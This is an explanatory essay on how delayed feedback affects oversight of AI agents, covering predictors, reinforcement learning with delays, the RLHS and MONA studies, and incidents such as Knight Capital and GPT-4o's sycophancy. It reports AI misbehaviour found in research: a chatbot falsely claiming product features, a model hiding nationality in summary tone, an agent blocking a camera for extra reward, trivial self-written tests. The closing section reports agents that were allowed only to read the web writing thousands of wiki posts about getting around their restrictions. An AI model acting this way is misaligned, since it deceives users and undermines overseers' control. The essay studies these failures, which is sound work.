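An overseer can compensate for delay by acting on an estimate of what the agent is doing now instead of on the last report. Engineers call the rule or program that makes this estimate a predictor. An overseer with an accurate predictor can correct as strongly as if the reports were fresh, but if the predictor is inaccurate, strong corrections can make the agent's behaviour swing again. Researchers who train AI systems use a related idea when they forecast an action's consequences instead of waiting for them.

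### The Smith predictor

The engineer Otto Smith published the best-known predictor in 1957, for industrial processes that respond late. An overseer using it subtracts the pending corrections from the last observed error and corrects what remains. When a new report arrives, the overseer compares it with the prediction for that moment and adds any difference to the current estimate.

Take the team whose agent asks 10 questions a day too many. Its reports are two reviews old, and it removes 80 percent of the reported error at each review (g = 0.8). Without a predictor, the swings grew. With one, the team estimates the present error at review n as

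estimate = x(n−2) − c(n−2) − c(n−1)

where x is the error and c is the number of questions the team removed at each review. The first review removes 8. At the second, the report still reads 10, but the team subtracts the 8 it has already removed, estimates an error of 2 and removes 1.6. At the third, the report reads 10 again, the pending corrections add up to 9.6, and the team removes 80 percent of the remaining 0.4. The errors are 10, 2, 0.4 and 0.08, exactly as they would be with fresh reports.

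Counting only some of the pending corrections also helps. The average player in Sterman's beer games counted about a third of their pending orders. If the team counted the same share of its pending corrections, its swings would shrink by about 8 percent per review instead of growing by about 8 percent.

Engineers write the predictor in a more general form, which Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, gives as

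signal = y − y_delayed + y_now

Here y is the measurement, y_now is the output of a model without the delay, and y_delayed is the output of the same model with the delay. If the model is right, y and y_delayed cancel, and the controller acts on y_now alone. The condition for stability then no longer depends on the delay. For the team, the limit on g rises from 0.618 to 2, the same limit as with fresh data.

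The delay itself remains, however. If the agent suddenly starts asking five more questions a day, the team learns of it two reviews later, when a report comes in five higher than expected. A steady change is also a problem. Suppose new kinds of task add one question between each review and the next. The team's estimate leaves out the two questions added since the last report, so the error settles at 3.25, compared with 1.25 if the reports were fresh. The team could build this growth into its model, but only after noticing it.

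### When the model is wrong

The team's estimate depends on knowing how strongly its corrections work. Suppose they work twice as strongly as it assumes, so that the first review removes 16 questions instead of 8. The errors are then 10, −6, −9.2, −9.8, 2.8, 7.9 and 9.5. The swings shrink by only about 4 percent per review, and the error takes about 60 reviews to settle within one question of the target. If the corrections work 2.5 times as strongly as assumed, the errors are 10, −10, −14, −14.8, 9, 18.6 and 21.5, and they keep growing. The swings grow whenever the corrections are more than about 2.13 times as strong as assumed. Corrections weaker than assumed do less damage. At half the assumed strength, the error still settles, though it eventually shrinks by only 19 percent per review.

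The team can also misjudge the delay. Suppose the reports are three reviews old but the team thinks they are two. At the fourth review, the report still shows an error of 10, but the team no longer counts its first correction as pending, so it removes most of the original error a second time. The error goes from 0.1 to −6.4, and later swings grow. The swings also grow if the team overestimates the delay by one review, because it then subtracts corrections that the report already includes.

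With g = 0.6, the loop settles in both cases. When the team underestimates the delay, the error is at most one question from the thirteenth review on. For the loop to settle, g must be below 0.682 if the team underestimates the delay by one review, and below 0.707 if it overestimates the delay by one. Without a predictor, a team whose reports were three reviews old would have to keep g below 0.445. Even a predictor with the wrong delay therefore allows stronger corrections than no predictor, but not as strong as the team might think. The team could avoid guessing the delay if each report listed the last correction the agent had received before the report was made.

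Wafi gives a more general test for linear systems that are stable by themselves. A mismatch between model and reality creates a leftover feedback loop, and the system is stable if that loop never amplifies a signal. When an overseer corrects a slowly fading error in proportion to its size, the system is stable if the correction strength multiplied by the mistake in the assumed delay is below 1. At a strength of 0.1 per hour, the assumed delay can be wrong by up to ten hours. If only the assumed strength is wrong, the test guarantees stability for corrections up to twice as strong as the overseer thinks. A loop that fails the test may still be stable.

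*From classical to Networked Control* (2020) extends this kind of test to a modified Smith predictor whose delays vary within known limits. Small errors in a predictor's model need not matter much. In a simulation in *Computer Aided Control System Design for Time Delay Systems using MATLAB* (2020), a predictor with a slightly wrong model did a little worse than an accurate one but still beat an ordinary controller.

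An overseer can also use fresh observations to improve the model. Suppose the team's corrections work twice as strongly as assumed, so the first report to show their effect gives −6 instead of the expected 2. If the team infers this from the report and halves its corrections, the error goes from −9.8 to −2 and then −0.4. The ordinary Smith predictor adds the gap between the reported and expected values to its estimate but keeps using the wrong correction strength.

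Revising the model is risky, though, because a single surprising report may have a cause other than an error in the model, such as an unusual batch of tasks. Revision also adds a second feedback loop. Wafi proves that a method for estimating the delay from a fixed record converges if its first estimate is near the true value, the rest of the model is exact and the record contains enough variation. The proof doesn't show that the loop stays stable if an overseer keeps revising the delay estimate while correcting the agent.

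### Errors that grow by themselves

The Smith predictor carries an old error forward unchanged, which is wrong if the error has since grown. According to *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022), the predictor cannot stabilize a system that is unstable on its own. It can handle a single integrator, a quantity that adds up its corrections and otherwise stays constant, like the number of questions in the team's example.

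A more elaborate predictor lets the old error grow as well. If an error grows by a factor q between reviews, the estimate becomes

estimate = q² · x(n−2) − q · c(n−2) − c(n−1)

If an error grows by 20 percent per review, a report of 10 that is two reviews old, with no corrections pending, means the present error is 14.4. But mistakes in the report grow in the same way. If the error doubles every ten hours, a twelve-hour delay multiplies a measurement mistake by 2.3, and a three-day delay multiplies it by about 147. In theory, an overseer who knows the delay and the growth rate exactly can handle any delay, but small mistakes soon make the estimate useless. *Reduction-Based Robustness Analysis of Linear Predictor Feedback for Distributed Input Delays* (2015) studies predictors of this general kind and shows that when the model is inexact, the delay affects the feedback loop again.

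A short trial of a predictor may not reveal instability. Wafi simulated a process controlled by a sticky valve, with delays of up to 300 seconds. One controller was trained by reinforcement learning without any delay. On a stable version of the process, it worked without a predictor for delays below about 20 seconds. With a Smith predictor, the controllers also followed the target on a version whose errors grow by themselves, although theory rules out lasting stability there. Wafi warns that these runs were limited in length and don't guarantee internal stability. A team that tests a predictor for a week could be misled in the same way.

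### Learning to act on old observations

In reinforcement learning, the delay problem usually concerns the agent itself, which has to act on old observations of its surroundings. One solution, which amounts to counting pending corrections, is to give the agent its own recent actions along with the old observation. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that this restores an ordinary decision problem, with no loss in the best achievable result. The difficulty is the number of combinations. With ten possible actions and a delay of five steps, each old observation can come with 100,000 different action sequences.

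The agent can instead forecast the present state and act on the forecast. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) points out that most such methods forecast one step at a time, so their errors compound exponentially with the delay. Its method forecasts all the missing states at once, which produced more accurate forecasts and better control in its tests.

*Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (López and Cruz, 2026) compared the two solutions on eight simulated control tasks with delays of 0 to 16 steps. The table shows five of the tasks for Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm. The score summarises performance over all delays, where 0 is the performance of a program that acts at random and 1 is the best single attempt by any of the algorithms.

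| Task | Old observation only | With the actions taken since | With a forecast of the present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pendulum | 0.182 | 0.813 | 0.740 |
| Reaching with an arm | 0.509 | 0.862 | 0.859 |
| Running on two legs ("HalfCheetah") | 0.034 | 0.187 | 0.349 |
| Hopping on one leg | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Walking on two legs | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.013 |

Both solutions help greatly on the first two tasks and hardly at all on the last two. This may again be because errors grow on their own, since a hopping or walking robot falls over without correction. The algorithm also matters. Another one, PPO, scored 0.289 on hopping with a forecast and 0.095 without.

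López and Cruz also tried using hindsight only during training. Their agent still acts on old observations, but the critic, which rates the agent's actions during training, uses the agent's actual state at the time, which later observations reveal. This method improved on Soft Actor-Critic in six of the eight tasks and raised the pendulum score from 0.182 to 0.634, but it performed poorly with delays of 16 steps. An overseer could similarly grade last week's corrections against what later reports revealed about the agent at the time.

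Irregular delays are harder to handle. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) notes that only the sum of the delays in observing, deciding and acting matters for a decision, but that random delays can also make observations arrive out of order. A common remedy is to hold every action back until the longest possible delay has passed, which makes the delay known but keeps it at its maximum.

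*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2025) instead has the agent prepare a different action for each possible arrival time. A small program next to the machine picks the right one when the message arrives. This method outperformed earlier ones on every benchmark except one, where it came close to the best. An overseer could similarly write corrections that depend on what the agent finds when it reads them. For example, "If any invoices still have no confirmed currency when you read this, stop and ask" works whether or not the agent has already fixed the problem.

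*Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, a survey by Alves Neto (2026), recommends remembering past actions when delays are short and fixed, and using predictors when they are long but regular. For irregular delays, it recommends memory and training under many different delays. None of these methods guarantees safety, so Alves Neto advises adding explicit safety constraints where failures could be dangerous.

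### Rating simulated consequences

The consequences of a language model's advice may take weeks to appear. Developers who train models on human ratings usually avoid the wait by asking for a rating right after the conversation. The rating then depends on the person's forecast of the outcome, and the model can influence that forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, showed that training on such ratings can teach a model to mislead people. In their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, evaluators see a simulated outcome before they rate the conversation.

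In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing between three products. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the rating. Liang and colleagues scored each result by its true utility, which was −1 if the customer bought a product without the feature they needed and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

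When Llama 2 7B was trained on immediate ratings, users rated it almost perfectly, but its true utility was −0.71. It had learned, for instance, to claim that products had features they lacked. When it was trained with simulated outcomes instead, its true utility was 0.18. Liang and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B with 200 people, half of whom used each version of the chatbot.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated outcomes |
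|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, so immediate ratings would not have revealed the difference.

The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, its true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator doesn't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations. This argument is convincing for random errors in the simulation but less so for systematic ones. If a simulator always overrated cheap laptops, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them, even if it described them honestly.

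The outcome in these experiments was also easy to simulate, because it depended mainly on whether a product had the required feature. Simulating how a database change will affect a company's accounts a month later would be much harder. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more adaptive simulation.

### Approval instead of outcomes

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) identifies a danger in training agents on later outcomes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn a plan whose early steps make a later check easier to fool. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead trains the agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's forecast of how useful that action will be. What happens later does not affect the training of that action.

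Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, the model scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications without naming the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from its summary. By design, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for some applicants. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

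The third setting is a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The agent can earn extra reward by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the published data that an agent with ordinary training did this 91.5 percent of the time, while an agent with MONA never did and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

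These figures assume that the overseer's forecast is perfect. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the forecast in the grid, the agent did the task less reliably. They still found settings in which it performed well without blocking the camera, but these required the agent to learn from rewards several steps ahead. Heath replaced the perfect forecast with one learned from examples. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and all were at least 300 times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may have learned too little to block the camera.

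If a forecast is wrong in a consistent way, the agent learns to do whatever the overseer mistakenly approves of. MONA does not prevent this if the agent can exploit the mistake with a single action. It also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that experts at first took for a blunder. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that short-sighted training lowers performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit approval. The paper still predicts that the method will considerably reduce the opportunities for cheating.

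RLHS and MONA give opposite advice about showing outcomes to overseers. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues tested approval based on simulated outcomes, with a frozen copy of the model making the loan decision from the summary. The model again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. They conclude that overseers should judge whether a plan seems good without seeing its results, and should deal with flattery and false claims by other means. But Liang and colleagues' experiments show how badly people can judge when they don't see the results.

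Both findings can be true, because the better signal is the one that is harder for the agent to manipulate. In the billing example, filling in US dollars might have looked reasonable to someone approving the step, while a simulated monthly total would have exposed the mistake. But an agent rewarded for good monthly totals might learn to adjust the totals. Approval therefore seems safer when the agent can influence the outcome measure, and simulated outcomes are probably better when it mainly influences what people expect. Neither study tested whether its method prevents the swings that delayed corrections cause.

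### Choosing a remedy

An overseer can also reduce the effects of delay without an elaborate forecast. The table compares four simpler remedies.

| Remedy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the delay | More frequent reviews, with less evidence for each decision | The error leaves no visible trace for a long time |
| Correct more gently | Errors last longer | The error grows faster than the corrections remove it, or its harm is irreversible |
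| Count pending corrections | A complete record of corrections and their expected effects | The delay or the strength of the corrections is very different from what the overseer assumes |
| Pause the agent until the effect is visible | Lost working time | The surroundings keep changing, or the effect shows only when the agent works |

Of these methods, only shortening the delay also reveals new errors sooner, but it may not be enough alone. If the team's reports were one review old instead of two, and the team still removed 80 percent of the reported error at each review, the swings would die out, but they would shrink by only about 11 percent per review. The team would also have to remove a smaller share of the reported error each time. Reviewing more often also takes more attention.

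Gentler correction needs no model, so it is the easiest remedy to apply when an overseer knows little about the agent. In the team's example, removing 30 percent at each review took nine reviews to bring the error permanently within one question, while an accurate predictor took two. The two remedies also work well together. When corrections are twice as strong as assumed, a predictor reduces the swings by 4 percent per review with g = 0.8 and by 17 percent with g = 0.4.

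Counting pending corrections is the simplest form of the Smith predictor, and when an error stays constant unless corrected, the predictor does nothing more. This takes little effort when a team can record the size of each correction, such as a cut in a spending limit. For a rewritten instruction, nobody may know how large an effect to record. The record also has to include other overseers' corrections, such as a vendor's changes to default settings. If the estimate leaves out the agent's own repairs, which researchers can so far predict only roughly, it will lead overseers to make corrections that are no longer needed.

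Pausing does more than the waiting that Ferrell's operators practised, because it stops the agent from producing new errors while the overseer decides. But a pause doesn't undo errors in work the agent has already passed on. If another program sends out the invoices at six in the morning, customers will receive wrong bills even if the billing agent has been paused since two.

The data also keeps changing while the agent is paused. Wikman and colleagues point out that delay is harmless only if nothing changes between an observation and the action based on it. During a seven-hour pause, customers pay bills, staff edit records and new invoices arrive. When the agent resumes, its plan is based on seven-hour-old data, so it has to check the current records before it writes anything. If the migration stopped halfway, staff may have worked with a mixture of old and new records, in which case the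 pause itself has caused damage.

Pausing some agents is risky. An agent that defends a network leaves it open to intruders while paused, so its overseer would need a substitute, such as a simple set of blocking rules. If the effect of a correction shows only while the agent is working, the overseer can first give it a few small, reversible tasks and resume the rest once those show that the correction worked.

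## Case reports of late and excessive corrections

In several documented incidents, people corrected an automated system too late, and in at least one, their correction made the fault worse. In 2012 a trading firm spread a software fault to more of its computers while trying to remove it. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT too flattering, and about three months later users complained that a new model was too cold. These records are strong evidence that corrections came late, but much weaker evidence that delay made them excessive.

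### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital Americas was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission order that settled the case, the router's failure began with code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

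The old code sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the old code. In July 2012 it installed new code that was meant to replace the old code and reused its on-off setting. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the setting still started the old code, which no longer stopped sending orders when the customer's order was complete.

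| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Automated e-mails start to report an error that names the old code; staff receive 97 of them before the market opens, and nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, the faulty server floods it with orders, and senior staff see a large position building up |
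| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff search for the cause while the router keeps trading, and at some point remove the new code from the other seven servers |
| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stops the orders |

The router made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control such risks.

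Removing the new code was an understandable mistake, because the trouble had started on the first day the new code was in full use, and going back to the last version that worked is a common remedy. But the seven servers were working correctly because they had the new code. Without it, further customer orders set off the old code on those servers too. In terms of the delay equation, this correction pushed in the wrong direction. The SEC does not say when staff made the change or how much of the loss it caused.

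A lagging display may have made it harder for staff to notice that the change had backfired, although the SEC does not make this connection. The program that displayed Knight's positions fell behind during heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures. It also raised no alarms and did not show the limits that applied, so staff had to know them.

In the billing example, most of the delay passed before anyone noticed the error. At Knight, senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened, so nearly all the damage came after someone had noticed the problem. The staff could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from, and nobody had told the technicians when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The SEC concluded that the technicians needed clear guidance on this.

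An automatic stop would have been much faster. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. At that morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one of its trading groups.

Knight's slower reviews had also failed. In October 2011 one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow. A firm's corrections can therefore be too small at one level of oversight and harmful at another.

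The router was an ordinary program, so its failure is relevant to AI agents only by analogy. A team that hurriedly restores an agent's earlier instructions could make a similar mistake, for example if the old version contains a rule that a later edit cancelled.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traces much of the crash to an automated program that sold S&P 500 futures contracts.

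A mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price. If other traders quickly resold the contracts they bought from it, volume rose and the program sold faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would sell 1,800 in the next. If rapid reselling doubled the volume, it would sell 3,600.

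*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this loop. In positive feedback, a response strengthens the change that caused it, whereas a correction is supposed to oppose the error. The program relied on data up to a minute old, but it would have sold faster as volume rose even with current data, so delay is not needed to explain the fall.

The price of the futures fell by more than 5 percent in the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause and urged regulators to require similar ones in all markets. CME Group had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but the joint report also found that selling pressure eased and buying interest increased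 during the pause.

The pause probably worked by giving other traders time to place buy orders, rather than by slowing the selling program. Five seconds without trading would remove only about a twelfth of a normal minute's volume from the program's calculation, and the program kept selling until about 2:51 p.m., while prices were rising.

Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically when prices moved abnormally, which left fewer buyers for individual shares. Some of those shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and a few sold for a penny. The exchange had stopped buyers and sellers together, but the firms' withdrawal removed buyers while the remaining sellers kept trading. An overseer of AI agents could do similar damage by switching off a monitor that seems faulty and leaving the agents it covers running.

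### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

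Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the full one about five days after.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, and OpenAI decided to go ahead. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

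OpenAI added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It then relied partly on users' approval to judge the result, which helped hide the problem. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI acknowledges that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Liang and colleagues found the same weakness in their experiments with immediate ratings.

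Restoring an old version is safer than adjusting the current one because it returns the model to a known state. Knight's experience shows that the known state has to be a good one, and OpenAI's restored version was at least better than the update. OpenAI also says it restored the old version slowly to avoid causing new problems.

The company also said it would change its training to steer models away from sycophancy and would test for sycophancy before future releases. These corrections could affect only later models, so they were still pending after the restoration had removed the update's flattery.

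### Complaints that GPT-5 was cold

OpenAI released its next main model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025 (Sternlicht, 2025, *Here's everything in GPT-5 that's new and different*). It planned to withdraw the older models at the same time. Many users found GPT-5 cold and its answers short. Just over 24 hours later, chief executive Sam Altman said that GPT-4o would return (Tangermann, *OpenAI Announces That It's Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash*).

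About a week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 itself "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reported that the warmer version also drew complaints. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer about to launch a product based on GPT-5 objected that "Great question!" now appeared where it had not before.

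The table follows the tone into 2026, using OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for the changes from November on.

| Date | Change to the default tone | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2025 | GPT-4o update | Warmer |
| 27 April 2025 | New instructions, then the previous version | Cooler |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 released | Cooler |
| Mid-August 2025 | GPT-5 made friendlier | Warmer |
| 12 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant released | Warmer |
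| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made more conversational | Probably warmer |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant made more measured | Probably cooler |

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. From March to June it kept adjusting the style of newer models, but mostly to fix faults other than coldness or excessive warmth, such as needless caveats, teasing offers to say more and too many emojis.

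### Oscillation or different users

The events in the table could be an oscillation. On this reading, the flattery in April led OpenAI to train against sycophancy, the correction overshot in GPT-5, and the complaints in August led to a warmer tone that needed cooling again in February. The measures still pending in April make this plausible, because OpenAI had already removed the worst flattery by the time they took effect. But Tangermann describes even the restored GPT-4o as sycophantic, so there was probably still some sycophancy to correct. It is also unclear how much of GPT-5's coldness came from those measures.

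The tone turned from warmer to cooler on 27 April 2025 and again on 10 February 2026, so one full swing took 289 days. In the delay equation, a swing that persists or grows takes at most four times as long as the delay. If delay caused this swing, it would have to be at least about ten weeks. OpenAI responded to complaints much faster, within about three days in April and eight in August. Training a new model and learning how users receive it could take that long. But a single full swing, across several models and without any measurement of warmth, is very little evidence for a cycle.

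The changes could also be separate decisions about what different people want. In its first statement on the April update, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default could suit them all. Suppose half of them want a warmth of 3 out of 10 and the other half want 7. If OpenAI moves the default from 7 to 3, the complaints will come from the second group instead of the first. They would alternate between the groups with every such change, even if OpenAI heard each complaint immediately.

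Altman seems to have favoured this explanation. In a post of 15 August 2025, quoted in BGR's *AI Personality Changes*, he described letting users customise ChatGPT's style as the real solution. OpenAI revised its choice of tones in November and added separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm in December. These controls don't show which explanation is right, because they would help in either case. They let people choose different tones, and also let each person correct the tone at once instead of waiting for OpenAI to do it.

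Differences in users' preferences explain the August 2025 complaints better than overshooting does, because people complained in opposite directions about the same model within days. Overshooting may still have contributed to GPT-5's coldness. OpenAI could test this by asking the same group of users to rate each new version. If people who had found GPT-4o too warm also found GPT-5 too cold, the correction probably went too far, but if the complaints came from different people, it may not have overshot at all.

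A less visible change in early 2026 took longer to correct but did not lead to an overcorrection. On 10 January OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster answers, and unintentionally shortened it at the "Extended" setting too. It restored that setting on 4 February, 25 days later. Anthropic's similar reversal in Claude Code took 34 days. Both companies returned to a level they had used before, so neither had to guess how large the correction should be.

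### Why the cause is hard to establish

These cases show that late corrections happen and that a hurried correction can make a fault worse. They can't show how often either happens, because a quick correction that works rarely leads to an official investigation or a public apology. They also can't isolate the effect of delay, because each incident happened only once. Nobody can rerun the Knight incident with a faster display to see whether Knight's staff would still have removed the new code.

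A company that adjusts a chatbot's tone every week could test the effect of delay by randomly splitting its users into two groups. It would adjust the tone for one group using yesterday's ratings and for the other using ratings three weeks old, with the same rule for turning ratings into changes. If the tone swung only in the group with the old ratings, delay would very probably be the cause.

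## Observed delays in deployed agents and the settings most at risk

Most coding agents stop within a minute, so users can correct them almost immediately. Longer delays occur in unattended runs, large groups of agents and law, but delays in these settings have been measured far less. The length of a delay is a poor guide to its danger, because an hour can be more harmful than a week if errors double every ten minutes during the hour and don't grow during the week.

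### How long agents run between checks

The most detailed usage data come from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long turns last. A turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has changed little, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

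Long turns matter out of proportion to their number. If 999 turns last 45 seconds each and one lasts 45 minutes, the long one takes up nearly 6 percent of the agent's working time, and an error in its first minute can affect the other 44. Turn length is only a rough guide to feedback delay, because a user who reads along may step in after a few seconds, while one who is at lunch when the agent stops won't correct anything until they return.

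People oversee the agent differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions that share exceeds 40 percent. Over a similar range, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in, which means experienced users more often check actions after they happen instead of before. This is reasonable for code, which they can test and restore, but would be riskier for e-mails to customers. Experienced users may also interrupt more often simply because they take on harder tasks.

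In about a third of the interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of these users may have interrupted an agent that was still working because they hadn't yet seen a result, but the data can't distinguish them from users whose agent had actually stopped.

The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Asking before acting removes the feedback delay for that decision if somebody is there to answer. The agent in the billing example could have asked about the currency at 11 p.m., but it would then have waited until morning for an answer.

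Newer figures are in actions instead of minutes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off around ten actions on average, sometimes over 100. Prompts from people whom a classifier rated as experts in the task set off 12 actions, compared with five for novices. The agent does more between an expert's checks, but among sessions that ran into trouble, 15 percent of those rated expert ended in verified success, compared with 4 percent of those rated novice.

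Both sets of figures on Claude Code describe interactive sessions. According to Anthropic, unattended runs make up a substantial share of activity. Their delays are probably much longer. A separate sample of nearly a million tool calls through the company's API includes other kinds of agent. People appeared to be involved in 87 percent of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. About 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight that nobody could undo in the morning. A language model made these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

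### Why task length is not running time

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that public models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours with a 50% success rate, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is rather than how long an agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that worked five times as fast would finish a 27-hour task in about five and a half hours.

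Time horizons don't measure how long people leave agents alone. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns against comparing the two directly because METR's tests involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas Claude Code users interrupt the agent and it pauses to ask them questions. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data on research inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

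The horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that models make the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

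A longer horizon matters for oversight because it lets people delegate more work before checking it, but it doesn't mean they can rely on the result. Agents fail half of their attempts at tasks as long as their horizon, and a person who looks only at the finished work may learn of a failure hours after the error that caused it.

### How soon companies and regulators respond

Companies rarely publish how quickly they review their agents' actions. One of the few figures comes from June 2026, when OpenAI agents that were only supposed to read the internet found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. They made 18,000 posts, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes researchers who say that the activity plummeted a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened. The one-day figure excludes the time the agents spent posting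 before OpenAI noticed.

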